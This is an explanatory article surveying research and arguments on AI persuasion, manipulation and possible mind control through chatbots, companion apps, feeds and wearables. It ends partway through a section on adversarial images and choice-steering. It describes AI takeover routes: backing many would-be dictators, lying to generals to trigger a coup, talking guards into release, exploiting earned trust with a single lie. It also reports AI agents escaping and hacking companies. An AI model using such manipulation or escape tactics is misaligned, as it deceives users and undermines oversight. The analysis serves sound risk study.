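# Could AI Take Control of Human Minds Through Consumer Products? The Evidence on AI Persuasion and Manipulation

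## What control over a mind would mean and which products could carry it

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to change what people believe, want or do by communicating with them. It became a separate research subject with large language models, the text-trained systems behind today's chatbots, which can discuss almost anything with almost anyone and adjust to each reply. Some writers on AI risk fear that a very capable AI could go far beyond ordinary persuasion and steer people at will, or take over their minds, through products already in daily use, such as chat assistants, companion apps, social media feeds, search engines and wearable devices.

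Persuasion is easy to confuse with control, so this section first defines the terms. A study in which a chatbot shifts opinions on tax policy provides little evidence about whether a chatbot could make someone sign over a house.

### Persuasion, manipulation, deception, coercion and control

Suppose Dana asks the assistant on her three-year-old phone whether the phone needs replacing. The company that runs the assistant also sells phones.

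The assistant could persuade her to buy a new phone by comparing its price with that of a new battery, listing what the new phone does better, and leaving her to check the figures and decide. It could also manipulate her without saying anything false. Earlier chats show that she dreads losing the pictures of her late father, so the assistant brings up sudden phone failures late in the evening, when she is tired, and mentions that a discount ends at midnight. It could deceive her by saying that security updates for her model have stopped when they will continue for another two years. Or it could coerce her by locking the pictures until she places an order, which hardly depends on what she believes.

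Control over Dana's mind would go further than any of these. She would buy the phone because the controller had chosen that outcome, and she would throw her old one into a river just as reliably if the controller had chosen that. Control in this sense has to be dependable and extend to things the person would otherwise refuse to do, and a salesman who wins over one customer in five meets neither condition.

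El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, arrange most of these terms in a tree. Influence, the broadest term, divides into coercion, exploitation (taking unjust advantage of someone's circumstances) and persuasion. Persuasion covers any attempt to shape a belief or action that the person could in theory resist. It divides into rational persuasion, which uses facts and sound reasons, and manipulation. An AI's output is manipulative only if it is likely to form, strengthen or change someone's beliefs, preferences or behaviour, does so by misrepresenting things or exploiting biases and mental shortcuts, and is likely to damage the person's decision-making. Deception is manipulation that creates a false belief.

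Other writers, such as Simon (2026) in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, use "persuasion" only for the rational half, which is giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject. This narrow sense is cleaner, but El-Sayed and colleagues concede that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice. They give the example of a fitness coach who cites good medical evidence and shames the client about his body in the same session. Researchers who record only a person's opinion before and after a chat cannot tell the two apart.

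The distinction still matters, because manipulation can wrong someone even when things turn out well. Dana may end up with a phone that suits her and still have a complaint about the midnight discount. Rational persuasion can also end badly. For example, an honest argument for feeding a child a nutritious meal does harm if the child has an unknown allergy.

The philosophical concept of "global manipulation" is a closer match for control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) defines it as the radical reprogramming of all or most of a person's mental states, and distinguishes it from ordinary manipulation, such as guilt trips and flattery. Victims of ordinary manipulation still make choices, though bad ones. Global manipulation appears mainly in thought experiments about free will, where it happens through supernatural intervention, direct engineering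 of the brain or extreme indoctrination. The fear about consumer products is in effect that a chat window or a pair of smart glasses could reprogram someone just as radically.

### Whether a machine without intentions can manipulate

Many definitions of manipulation require intention. An influential one, from *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019), is intentional and covert influence on a person's decisions that exploits weak points in how the person decides. This definition fits a con man well, but it is hard to apply to an algorithm because it requires intention.

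Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024), a plain-language version of the paper *Manipulative Machines* by Pepp and colleagues, describes a hypothetical case. An engineer at Instagram builds an algorithm to suggest videos and advertisements that will interest users, and measures interest by viewing time and clicks. After training, the algorithm shows people extremist propaganda alongside advertisements for guns, because both sympathisers and horrified viewers keep watching. This looks like manipulation, although the engineer neither wanted nor foresaw it and nobody else seems to have intended it.

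One response is to look harder for an intention among the people responsible. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) infers an intention from how a designer describes the product, as when the maker of the companion app Replika advertises an emotional connection with an AI that seems almost human. Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, doubts that this works in general. A company's public statements are carefully managed and usually too vague to show an intention to manipulate. Individual employees may be unable to foresee what the whole system will do. And the claim that the algorithm itself has intentions is too controversial to build a case on.

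The other response drops the requirement, but far too much then counts as manipulation. A stranger who looks like a recovering drinker's former partner may set off a craving that bypasses his judgement, without manipulating him. Pepp and colleagues therefore add the condition that the behaviour must occur partly because of its influence. The algorithm meets this condition because it shows propaganda on the basis that propaganda keeps people watching. The stranger does not, since the effect on the drinker doesn't explain the resemblance. Klenk (2024) reaches a similar conclusion in *Rethinking Manipulation*, where he defines manipulation as influence that aims at a goal and is indifferent to whether it shows people reasons. YouTube's "watch next" recommendations would qualify, since revealing reasons plays no part in how they are chosen.

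Graff objects that nobody can fully explain the output of a deep neural network, so a test that depends on explanations may be impossible to apply. He would rather ask whether an influence predictably puts people's autonomy at risk and whether the influencer could have refrained. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) uses "intent" in a weaker sense, applying it to systems that reliably act on incentives to manipulate. The paper makes no claim about machine minds, and it leaves the designers responsible. The question of intent also arises with deception. According to *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), an assistant built to satisfy its user may say things that make it seem more helpful than it is, without literally intending anyone to believe a falsehood.

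Most of this dispute is about blame. The midnight discount affects Dana the same way whether an engineer planned it or it emerged from training, and a definition that required a plan would exclude the cases that learning systems are most likely to produce. The functional definition is the useful one for asking what AI can do to people: manipulation is influence that gets around people's judgement by deceiving them or exploiting their weaknesses.

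### Five levels of persuasive power

An informal scale helps to keep weak and strong claims apart. Writers disagree about how far up it an AI could get.

1. **Subhuman.** The AI persuades less well than a friend or a decent salesperson. It can bring someone round to a well-supported explanation, or get Dana to change her battery settings.
2. **Ordinary human.** It does about as well as a person in her life who really wants something, or the best salesperson in a local shop. It sells Dana the phone, provided that she was half inclined to buy one.
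3. **Charismatic leader.** It matches the most persuasive people in history and can give someone goals they never had. Dana leaves her job to campaign for the phone company. Human leaders have managed this only with some people, in some circumstances.
4. **Hypnotic.** The effect is much stronger than any human's, though still limited. In the first variant, the AI has a charismatic leader's skill but applies it to millions of people at once, with a different approach to each and a single goal behind them all. In the second, it gets individuals to do some things that they would never normally do, by means that look incomprehensible. Dana gives her phone to a stranger and cannot say why.
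5. **Arbitrary behavioural control.** The AI can produce any action of which the body is capable. A certain noise plays and Dana's hand opens.

Superpersuasion, meaning persuasive ability clearly beyond that of the most persuasive humans, starts at level four. Control over a mind starts somewhere in the second variant of that level and is complete only at level five. The scale combines how strongly one person is influenced with how many people are influenced. The first variant of level four mostly increases the number of people, so AI persuasion could seriously harm a society even if nobody in it were under anything like hypnosis.

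### Three possible controllers

"AI takes control" leaves open who is doing the controlling, and the candidates differ in what they want and what they can get at.

The first is the company that runs the product. It sets the training goals, holds the user data and decides what appears on the screen. Its motive is usually money. Graff describes how social media platforms train their ranking models to maximise time on the platform, interactions with posts and clicks on advertisements. Companies that run chat products have begun to acquire a similar interest. The Keyword's *chatgpt hits 900 million weekly active users* reports that OpenAI has tested labelled advertisements beneath ChatGPT's replies in the United States. A company can also manipulate its users without anyone there deciding to.

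Outsiders who use AI, such as fraudsters, political campaigns or foreign governments, have less opportunity than the company that runs the product. They can write messages with a language model or run fake accounts, but they do not normally have the product's data on its users, and they have to compete with everyone else for attention.

The last candidate is an AI that pursues its own goals. It would have whatever access its product gave it, possibly in a very large number of conversations at once. Because the company can inspect the logs and retrain the AI, it would also have to hide its purpose. This check is limited because, as El-Sayed and colleagues point out, no human reviews the vast majority of what chatbots and users write to each other. The evidence for each controller is separate. Proof that a company's feed keeps people scrolling does not show that an AI has any plan for them,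 and even an AI that did might lack a good way to carry it out.

### The products

A consumer channel is an everyday product through which an AI reaches people. The main channels differ considerably in what information they can collect and what they can do with it.

| Channel | What it can learn about a user | What it can do to a user |
|---|---|---|
| Chat assistant | Questions, drafts, plans and worries, often kept from one conversation to the next | Argue back, choose which facts to mention, adapt to each reply |
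| Companion app | Moods, loneliness, family and romantic life | Flatter, express affection, claim to need the user |
| Social media feed | Clicks, likes, comments, cursor movements, reading time, location | Choose and order what the user sees, and what comes just before an advertisement |
| Search engine | What the user wants to know, and when | Rank the sources, or write an answer that replaces them |
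| Wearable device | Depending on its sensors, movement, heart rate, nearby speech or the wearer's view | Speak up or show a prompt at a chosen moment |
| Personal agent | Mail, calendar, files and purchases that the user opens to it | Write, book, buy and sort on the user's behalf |

Graff illustrates how a feed can influence someone without making an argument. A woman scrolls past photographs of her friends at parties and grows dissatisfied with her evenings at home. The feed then shows her an ad for concert tickets, because the algorithm has learned that people like her tend to click on such ads at that point.

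Unlike a feed, a chatbot can influence people through conversation. El-Sayed and colleagues note that it can adjust its approach in real time and, over a long relationship, influence them in steps too small to notice.

Personal agents are the newest channel. At its developer event in September 2026, OpenAI launched agents called "dots", which it says can take on ongoing responsibilities. *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse* (Forlini, 2026) presents them as competition for Meta's Muse. Agents complicate the question of what counts as control over a mind, because they can change a person's situation without changing the person's mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells a case in which a man feigns a suicide attempt to get into a psychiatric ward. He fools the police officer who brings him in. The psychiatrist sees through the act, but hospital rules force her to admit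 him anyway. An agent that filled Dana's calendar so that she missed an appointment would be treating her as the man treated the psychiatrist, by changing her situation rather than her mind.

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users. ChatGPT passed a billion in under four years, while Facebook took eight and a half, according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*. These figures show how many people a channel could reach, but the number who encounter a persuasive message in it is usually far smaller.

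### How to read the experiments

Most of the evidence consists of average shifts in opinion. Simon describes probably the largest public study of this kind, by the UK's AI Security Institute and others, in which more than 42,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with chatbots. Their opinions moved by about 10 points on a 0-to-100 scale, compared with a control group. He likens this to walking into a bar mildly against beer and leaving lukewarm about it, still preferring wine.

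The people in the control group are similar, picked at random, and do not get the persuasive conversation. Their opinions may drift too, because of the news or because people answer differently the second time. Researchers subtract that drift from the opinion change among people who had the conversation, and the remainder is the conversation's effect.

Studies use different scales, so researchers often convert results into standard deviations (SD), a measure of how spread out the answers are. If the answers in a group had an SD of 25 points, a shift of 10 points would be 0.4 SD. If opinions followed a bell curve, that shift would move a person from the middle of the group to above roughly 66 per cent of it.

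If support for a policy goes from 40 to 44 per cent, it has risen by 4 percentage points, or by 10 per cent, which sounds bigger. Points on an opinion scale are different from percentage points, so an average shift of 10 points does not mean that one person in ten changed sides. A conversation that moves opinion by 10 points is 43 per cent more effective than a written message that moves it by 7, though the difference is 3 points.

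Preregistration means researchers publish which outcomes they will measure and how they will analyze them before they collect the data. Without it, a team that measured twenty outcomes could report only the two that happened to change.

The last term, the intent-to-treat effect, matters most when comparing laboratory results with ordinary life. It is the average effect on everyone researchers assign to a treatment, including those who ignore it. If researchers offer a chatbot to 1,000 people and only the 300 who use it shift, by an average of 10 points, the intent-to-treat effect is 3 points. The intent-to-treat effect and the effect on users can differ widely in a trial of ordinary use, but they are almost equal in an experiment that pays people to sit through a conversation, because nearly everyone gets the treatment.

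### From one conversation to a population

A simple model connects an experiment to a population:

*effect on a population = share exposed × effect on those exposed × share of the effect that lasts*

Take some invented numbers. A persuasive chatbot reaches 20 per cent of a country's adults, moves those it reaches by 10 points, and 40 per cent of the shift survives until the day that matters. The average opinion in the country moves by 0.20 × 10 × 0.40 = 0.8 points. A chatbot three times as persuasive would move it by 2.4. If the original chatbot reached everyone and nothing faded, the figure would be 10, the same as in the experiment. (An intent-to-treat effect already includes the people who never met the message, so multiplying it by the share exposed would count them twice.)

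A company can put a message in front of nearly all its users by changing a setting, but an outsider has to win their attention first, which Simon considers harder than persuading them. The formula assumes a single exposure, whereas a companion app might deliver one every evening for a year. It doesn't account for whether the effects of repeated exposures add up or wear off.

Its other weakness is that it relies on averages. A shift of 0.8 points could mean that everyone moved by a barely detectable amount, or that one person in a hundred moved by 80 points and the rest didn't move. The average is the same in both cases, although the first might tip a close election and the second would look much more like control.

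## Arguments that an advanced AI could steer people at will

The claim that a future AI could steer people at will rests on argument, because no one can run experiments on a system that hasn't been built. Some of the arguments assume an AI that understands people far better than any human does. Others require only an AI about as persuasive as a good politician, or would work even if the AI never lied.

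### From general intelligence to social skill

The oldest argument treats handling people as one more task for intelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), lists six "superpowers" that a very capable AI might have, and social manipulation is one of them. An AI with this power could recruit human supporters, talk governments into a course of action, or talk the people guarding it into letting it out. The reasoning goes like this:

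1. Working out what someone believes, wants and fears, and what to say to them as a result, is a cognitive task.
2. Once machines reach human level at a cognitive task, they usually go far past it.
3. AI companies are trying to build systems that can do every cognitive task a human can.
4. So if the companies succeed, AI will become far better than any human at getting people to do things.

The second premise has the most evidence behind it. In *The Problem*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's introduction to extinction risk, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) give the example of the board game Go, in which AI went within a year from never having won a match against the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the strongest. They don't think human ability is the upper limit in other fields either, and they say social skill is among the abilities AI companies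 aim to build.

Two of the contributors to that piece, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, make the case at length in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The Argument's review, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, considers the book strongest on what a superintelligence could do. The argument is that humanity loses to an AI that is smarter than any human who ever lived, can do anything that any human has done, carries out long-term plans and has no particular wish for people to flourish. That may well be true, but it assumes the point in dispute, that the AI would be a superb persuader. People have founded religions and talked armies into mutiny, and the argument starts from an AI that can do anything a human has done.

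Go is also a poor guide to persuasion. Its rules are fixed, every game ends with a clear result, and a program can play against itself millions of times. An AI cannot practise on a million copies of Dana, the phone owner from the previous section. It gets a few tries with her, the result may take weeks to show, and she may not be honest about it. Some tasks also limit how much extra intelligence can help. A careful ten-year-old can play noughts and crosses perfectly, so no AI could play it better. Persuasion surely leaves more room for skill, but nobody knows how much more.

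Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, is confident that no intelligence could find ten words that would make him kill himself: "Words don't work that way." His point is that intelligence can't fully make up for having too few moves. The best chess program will lose to a decent club player if it starts without its queen and both rooks, and ten words may be a worse handicap. Caplan is very likely right about the ten words, but his example combines the top level of the five-level scale with a tiny message and a completely unwilling listener. It doesn't show what an AI could persuade a willing listener to do if it had ten thousand words spread over a year.

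Yudkowsky tried to answer this kind of doubt with role-plays. Some people had told him they would keep a dangerous AI sealed in a box and refuse to let it out. In 2002 he offered to play the AI in a text chat of at least two hours, against a "gatekeeper" who stood to win a few dollars by refusing. The first two gatekeepers both let him out. He then played three more games for larger stakes, won one, lost two and stopped. He has never published the transcripts.

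Five secret games are weak evidence. The gatekeepers knew that they were typing to Yudkowsky, an acquaintance from the same small online circle, and that nothing dangerous was in the box, so they had little to lose by giving in. Real guards seem to do much better. Prisons hold plenty of intelligent people with years to try and a strong motive to leave, but they rarely talk their way out. Beth Barnes's *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021) mentions the games as a possible sign of what very persuasive humans can do, with the caveat that the details of the set-up may have helped. Still, the games are a reason to doubt people who say that they would just keep saying no.

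Recent experiments support a weaker version of the conclusion. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026) that AI beat champion debaters and professional canvassers, mainly because it supplied more information faster. After coaching, the experts could tie with an AI limited to human speed and message length. An AI that wins by supplying more information may have no special insight into its listeners, but the volume of information may be enough to steer them.

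### Many copies and plenty of time

The online essay *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* grew out of a conversation between two friends. One argued that there is roughly an efficient market for power, in which societies adapt and push back when somebody tries to take them over, whereas a hacker can seize a computer suddenly. The other pointed to people who had taken over countries anyway.

The essay's argument depends on three premises. First, humans have seized whole states. Second, the power they won would be enough for an AI's purposes, since twentieth-century dictators could order their subjects to build whatever infrastructure and weapons they wanted, as Stalin did with the atomic bomb. Third, an AI could back many would-be leaders at once, drop those who failed and put more effort into those who made progress. If all three hold, an AI only slightly more persuasive than the best humans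 could take over a country.

An example with invented numbers shows why the third premise matters. Suppose that each leader the AI backs has a one in a thousand chance of success. Any one leader will almost certainly fail, but if the AI backs 1,000 leaders and their chances are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. In a single country, their chances would not be independent. The leaders would compete for the same followers, a few prosperous years could make them all fail, and the exposure of one could expose the AI backing the rest. The chance of at least one success would therefore be lower, possibly much lower.

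The usual objection is that dictators were lucky in their times. Hitler's party won 2.6 per cent of the vote in 1928 and 37 per cent in July 1932, after the Depression had arrived. His persuasiveness had not grown in proportion. The essay answers that an AI can also wait for favourable conditions. Lenin failed for years until a war gave him an opening, and much of Leninism is advice on how to destabilise a stable society. Open, deliberate ambition for power is also far more common among dictators than among other people, which suggests that deliberately seeking power helps in gaining it.

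It probably does help, though even by the essay's account, most people with such ambitions fail. Waiting may also be harder for an AI than for Lenin, because AI companies keep retraining and replacing their models. A patient AI would have to make sure its plan continued after the company replaced it.

To show where an AI might find helpers, the essay points to cases of "AI psychosis", in which people have wrecked their lives for a chatbot persona. But it acknowledges that these people are probably more mentally ill than average, and driving someone into a delusion is much easier than getting them to carry out a plan. The head of an AI company would be a more useful convert. Through that person, an AI could reach everyone who uses the company's chatbot and all the software its models help to write. A commenter under the essay asks what an AI would do with its new power if it still needed humans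 to run civilisation. Another replies that it would convince everyone that AI was safe, speed up the introduction of robots, and then take over.

Barnes, who later founded the AI-testing organisation METR, reaches a similar conclusion by considering friends and spouses instead of dictators. She concedes that mass persuasion is weak. Only about 5 per cent of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017. Studies of propaganda have found effects of perhaps one or two percentage points of the vote, often from a few minutes of television a week. A partner or close friend probably has much more influence, because they spend many hours with the person. An AI company could give every voter a charismatic friend, which no campaign can do. If the main limit on persuasion is time spent with each person, an AI no more persuasive than an opinionated spouse could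 still have a very large effect on a society.

Barnes describes three systems that would worry her:

- **A highly competent persuader.** Someone talks to an AI avatar for as long as they like, after a warning that it may lie and fake its evidence. Half the time, they come away trusting it above their other sources for at least the next few days.
- **A companion.** After some months, about half of its users have an emotional bond with it. It affects their opinions as much as a fairly charismatic partner would, and whoever controls it chooses the opinions.
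- **An assistant.** It is so reliable on things people can check that about half of them also turn to it on things they can't, and let it filter their news.

She estimated a 15 per cent chance that a dedicated effort of around $100 million could produce the persuader at least a year before AI became capable of long-term strategic planning, and a 30 per cent chance each for the companion and the assistant. She called these numbers "very made-up". At $20 an hour, $100 million would pay testers for 5 million hours of conversation, or 30 million ten-minute chats, after which they would report whether their opinions had changed.

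Barnes points out that this is also a weakness of the plan. What people say right after a chat poorly predicts what they believe a month later, so this training might produce an AI that excels at getting polite agreement. The comparison with spouses is also weak. Good data on how much couples influence each other are hard to find, and couples agree partly because people choose partners who already think as they do.

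### Winning people over with good deals

*Persuasion as Market Making* (Binder, 2026) argues that honest persuasion alone could make an AI very powerful. In Binder's view, the easiest way to get people to do something is to show them truthfully that it would be good for them. An AI that knew what a great many people wanted could find far more mutually beneficial actions than any human could. It could take a cut each time and use the proceeds to learn more and find better deals. Any ability to manipulate people would add to this power.

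Binder compares this to the work of a market maker, a firm that is always ready to buy and sell shares and earns the difference between its two prices. The firm makes nothing tangible, but customers are happy to pay because they can trade whenever they like. His human example is Lyndon Johnson, as Robert Caro describes him in the biography *Master of the Senate*. When Johnson became the Democratic leader in the US Senate, the job carried almost no formal authority, and the two previous leaders had both lost their seats. Senators got their committee places largely by seniority, so they often didn't get the ones they wanted. Johnson treated all 203 places as possible trades. By persuading senators to swap, he could give them places they valued more, and they knew they owed those places to him. He brokered votes, campaign money and local projects in the same way. He became immensely powerful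 even though many senators disliked and distrusted him.

Suppose Dana has a parking space and needs someone to look after her dog, Omar likes dogs and wants piano lessons, and Lena teaches piano and needs somewhere to park. No two of them can trade, because in every pair one person has nothing the other wants. An AI assistant that serves all three can find a trade in which Dana lends Lena the space, Lena teaches Omar, and Omar looks after the dog. If each person gets something worth £100 a month, gives up something worth £40 and pays the AI £20, each is £40 a month better off and the AI collects £60.

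Suppose the AI arranges 1,000 such swaps, so that 3,000 people gain £40 a month each and the AI takes in £60,000. Suppose also that each person would rather not live alongside such a rich and well-connected AI, and puts the harm at £100 a month. Overall, each of them is £60 a month worse off. But if Dana alone pulls out, she loses her £40, while the AI loses only £60, or 0.1 per cent of its income. If the harm is in proportion to that income, pulling out spares her only about 10p, so she takes the deal, and everyone else does the same.

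Competition might prevent this. If a rival AI arranged the same swap for £5 a head, Dana would keep £55 and the rival would make only £15. She could also use her own AI to compare offers. Binder accepts that competition could shrink the AI's cut but doubts that the competition would stay even, because an AI that finds better trades can use the money and influence to pull further ahead. The example partly supports him. The number of possible three-way swaps grows roughly with the cube of the number of users, so an assistant with twice as many users has about eight times as many swaps to choose from. But people can use several assistants at once, and governments can break up a monopoly if they act in time.

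Another doubt is whether good deals persuade people at all. Health campaigns have told people for decades that exercise could lengthen their lives, yet many still don't exercise. One answer is that these people care more about comfort today than about health in thirty years, so the campaigns are offering them a bad deal by their own standards. This defends the argument, but if people's interests are whatever they act on, then flattering a vain man serves his interests, and it becomes harder to distinguish an honest deal from manipulation.

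Even if Binder is right, the AI he describes would not control anyone's mind, however powerful it became. It couldn't get Dana to throw her phone into a river unless it made doing so worthwhile for her.

An AI can also gain influence more directly by being useful. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that people will trust a capable AI because trusting it serves them well, not because it has a good sales pitch. The AI's influence then depends on whether they notice when something it tells them is off, and care enough to look into it. Once an assistant has been right about Dana's tax return, her rash and her boiler, checking its advice is nearly always a waste of her time. The AI could then mislead her with one well-chosen lie, without being especially eloquent, so deference may be a better word for this than persuasion.

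### Persuasion as an early route to takeover

The most recent version of this argument is Linch's *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (2026), written for the research organisation Forethought. Linch places today's AI within the human range of persuasive ability, but argues that AI can go well beyond the best humans and is reasonably likely to do so soon. Linch also argues that superhuman persuasion is a key ability in many of the earliest and most probable routes to an AI takeover. Even without a takeover, it could be catastrophic by spreading false beliefs while societies are trying to cope with advanced AI, or by fixing people in preferences they would have dropped on reflection. Linch concludes that people should do much more to guard against it.

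Linch uses "superhuman" to mean, for example, an AI that is better at politics than Bill Clinton and at diplomacy than Zhou Enlai. It doesn't have to hypnotise anyone or win every argument. Linch's use of "persuasion" covers lies, misleading selections of true facts, and appeals to emotion or identity, but not a robot threatening someone with a gun.

It also covers changing what people think others will do, which may show the link with takeover most clearly. Suppose each of ten generals would join a coup only if at least six of the others did. Each expects the rest to stay loyal, so nothing happens. An AI adviser that all ten trusted could tell each of them privately that the others had agreed to join. Nobody's values would have to change, and the lie would become true once the generals acted. The plan would fail if two of them checked with each other before then, so the AI would also need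 some influence over whom they talked to.

Persuasion matters most early on because an AI without robots or weapons needs people to do things for it. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, calls this a classic AI risk scenario and quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who predicted in 2023 that AI would become superhuman at persuasion well before it became superhuman at general intelligence.

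Linch now thinks superhuman persuasion is somewhat less likely to arrive before AI can do all of AI research by itself, and leans towards seeing a pause on AI as a higher priority. Most of the essay dates from before November 2026, when METR published its assessment of how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic, a leading AI company. That report and other news about the pace of progress changed Linch's mind about timing.

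This revision weakens the claim about takeover more than the claim that superhuman persuasion is possible. Automated researchers could presumably improve AI's persuasion along with its other abilities, but an AI that could do all that research might have better ways to gain power than talking to people. Barnes (2021) similarly argued that once AI can plan better than any human, manipulation is just one of its tools. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) reports that AI agents broke loose within OpenAI in May 2026 and were hacking other companies by July. In a similar incident at Anthropic, the AI did use social engineering, which means tricking people into helping. So hacking seems to be at least as early a route to power as persuasion.

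The other weakness is the assumption that skill at persuasion leads to influence. Linch concedes that industries that depend on persuasion have adopted language models only about as fast as other office work, and much more slowly than programming. Tadepalli, like Simon, attributes the gap to the difficulty of getting people's attention.

### Evolution, gullibility and circumstance

Evolution gives a more general reason to doubt the arguments that depend on skilled talk. Our ancestors gained by manipulating others and lost when others manipulated them. As Barnes notes, this should have left people fairly good at both persuasion and resistance, with few easy tricks for a machine to discover. Hardly anyone's survival depended on proving theorems, so one commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* expects superhuman mathematics long before superhuman persuasion. The commenter wavers, though,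 because language models are already somewhat persuasive. Deliberate attempts at mind control also have a poor record. Barnes mentions MKUltra, the CIA's research programme of the 1950s and 1960s, which had little success, although she suspects it was not very well run.

*We are already in a persuasion-transformed world and must take precautions* reverses the evolutionary argument. Any evolved mind is makeshift and works outside the environment that shaped it, so it ought to be full of weaknesses. Finding them takes records of how huge numbers of people behave for hours every day, which social media companies now have. Appetite is a fair parallel, since it evolved when sugar was scarce and food companies have found many ways to exploit it. But exploiting appetite makes people want a particular kind of food, and pushing everyone in the same direction is much easier than steering each person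 wherever the controller likes.

Barnes applies the evolutionary argument to short interactions with people one has no reason to trust, but humans also evolved to be less wary of those who have helped them for years. People could come to trust an assistant or a companion app in the same way.

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier takes the sceptical view in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), arguing that people are much less gullible than most of us suppose. They compare what they hear with what they already believe, and consider whether the speaker is competent and means well. If they didn't, liars would exploit them so badly that listening would stop being worthwhile. Propaganda, in his account, works mostly when it tells people what they were already inclined to think. Nazi radio, for example, stirred up hatred mainly in places with a history of antisemitism. Mercier also argues that many odd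 beliefs have little effect on behaviour. Most people who believed that a Washington pizzeria was hiding a child abuse ring did nothing about it, which is hard to explain if they believed it in the way they would believe that their own house was on fire.

This is good evidence against the idea that a clever stranger can talk anyone into anything, but it is less reassuring about a trusted assistant. The checks Mercier describes rely on signs of competence and goodwill, and an AI that has given good advice for years shows both signs, whatever its goals. He also thinks that good arguments do change minds, which would help an AI that can produce more of them than a champion debater.

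History's great persuaders succeeded partly because of the particular people they were dealing with. Rasputin had remarkable influence over the last Russian empress, who believed he could ease her son's haemophilia, but he failed to win over the noblemen who murdered him. Believers in superpersuasion sometimes answer that most people would fall for some charismatic person, even though any one such person fails with most people. They argue that an AI that could play all of these characters, and work out which one each person needed, would succeed far more often than any human has. That is possible, but much of what Rasputin offered a frightened mother came from his being a holy man who visited the palace. An AI would have to get the same effect through a screen, with someone who knew it was a machine.

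## Whether images, sounds or brain devices could bypass a person's judgement

The routes to influence in the previous section all depend on people coming to believe, trust or want something. A more alarming idea is that the right image or sound could act directly on the brain, the way a tap below the knee makes the leg kick, however sensible or suspicious the person was. The top of the five-level scale, where a noise plays and Dana's hand opens, would require something like this. Much of the idea's plausibility comes from a weakness that researchers found in machines.

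### Images that fool machines and people

An image classifier is a neural network that takes the colour values of a picture's pixels and gives a probability for each label in a fixed set, such as "elephant" or "clock". Someone with a copy of the network can start with a picture of an elephant, calculate which small change to each pixel would raise the probability of a wrong label, make all those changes at once, and repeat. The result, called an adversarial example, still looks like an elephant to people, but the network labels it a clock with high probability. A limit, usually written ε, keeps the changes small. If ε is 2, no colour value may differ from its original value by more than 2 on a scale from 0 to 255.

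Nobody has a copy of a person's brain to run this calculation on. But adversarial examples made for one network often fool others, even networks with a different design, so they might work on people too. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) tested this on 38 people. The researchers designed changes that fooled ten networks at once, added them to photographs, and showed each photograph for about a fifteenth of a second. The changes were large enough to notice (ε = 32). People who had to choose between "cat" and "dog" made more mistakes when the changes favoured the wrong animal than when the same changes were added upside down. In another test, the photograph showed neither animal, and people leaned towards the one the changes favoured. With unlimited time, people generally saw the photographs correctly.

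Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, report what appears to be the same experiment and put the increase in mistakes at 4 to 9 percentage points. They then removed the time limit and used much smaller changes. In one test, 389 people saw two versions of the same photograph, such as an omelette. One version had changes that made networks more likely to label it a cat, and the other had changes that favoured a different label. When asked which version looked more like a cat, people picked the expected one 52 per cent of the time when ε was 2, against 50 per cent for guessing. A network not used to design the changes picked it 85.3 per cent of the time. The changes had a real but tiny effect on how people answered an unusual question, and did not make anyone mistake the omelette for a cat.

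Some researchers doubt that people and machines agree even this much. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that agreement varied widely between people and between images, and fell almost to chance after controls for factors such as the experimenters' choice of images and answer options. The later omelette experiment avoids part of this problem because the same pair of pictures drew different choices depending on the question.

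Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, got far stronger effects by designing the changes with networks trained to resist adversarial examples. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose among nine kinds of animal. About 90 per cent of their answers no longer matched the original picture, and when the researchers aimed for a particular animal, people chose it 60 per cent of the time, against 11 per cent by chance. Random noise of the same overall size would have made no difference. It is less clear that anyone was fooled, because if faint changes to a picture of a frog make most people call it a dog, it is arguably now a picture of a dog.

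Elsayed et al. and Veerabadran et al. both worry that someone could alter a politician's photograph to make the face seem more trustworthy, but neither team tested this. To matter, the alteration would have to work better than choosing a flattering photograph, which people already do.

### An algorithm that learned to steer choices

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) tried to change what people chose rather than what they saw. An AI cannot practise on a million copies of one person, so they trained a neural network to imitate people, using records of 484 players of a simple game. A second algorithm, the adversary, practised on this network until it was good at steering the network's choices. They then tested the adversary on real players.

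In each round of the game, the player picked the left or right square and saw either a smiley face, worth one cent, or a sad face. The adversary chose in advance which squares would carry a reward. Its task was to make the player favour one side, but it had to give each side exactly 25 rewards over the game, so neither was better overall. The 157 players chose the target side 70 per cent of the time. The adversary had learned to place rewards on that side when the player was likely to pick it, and to use up the other side's rewards when the player was unlikely to pick that one.

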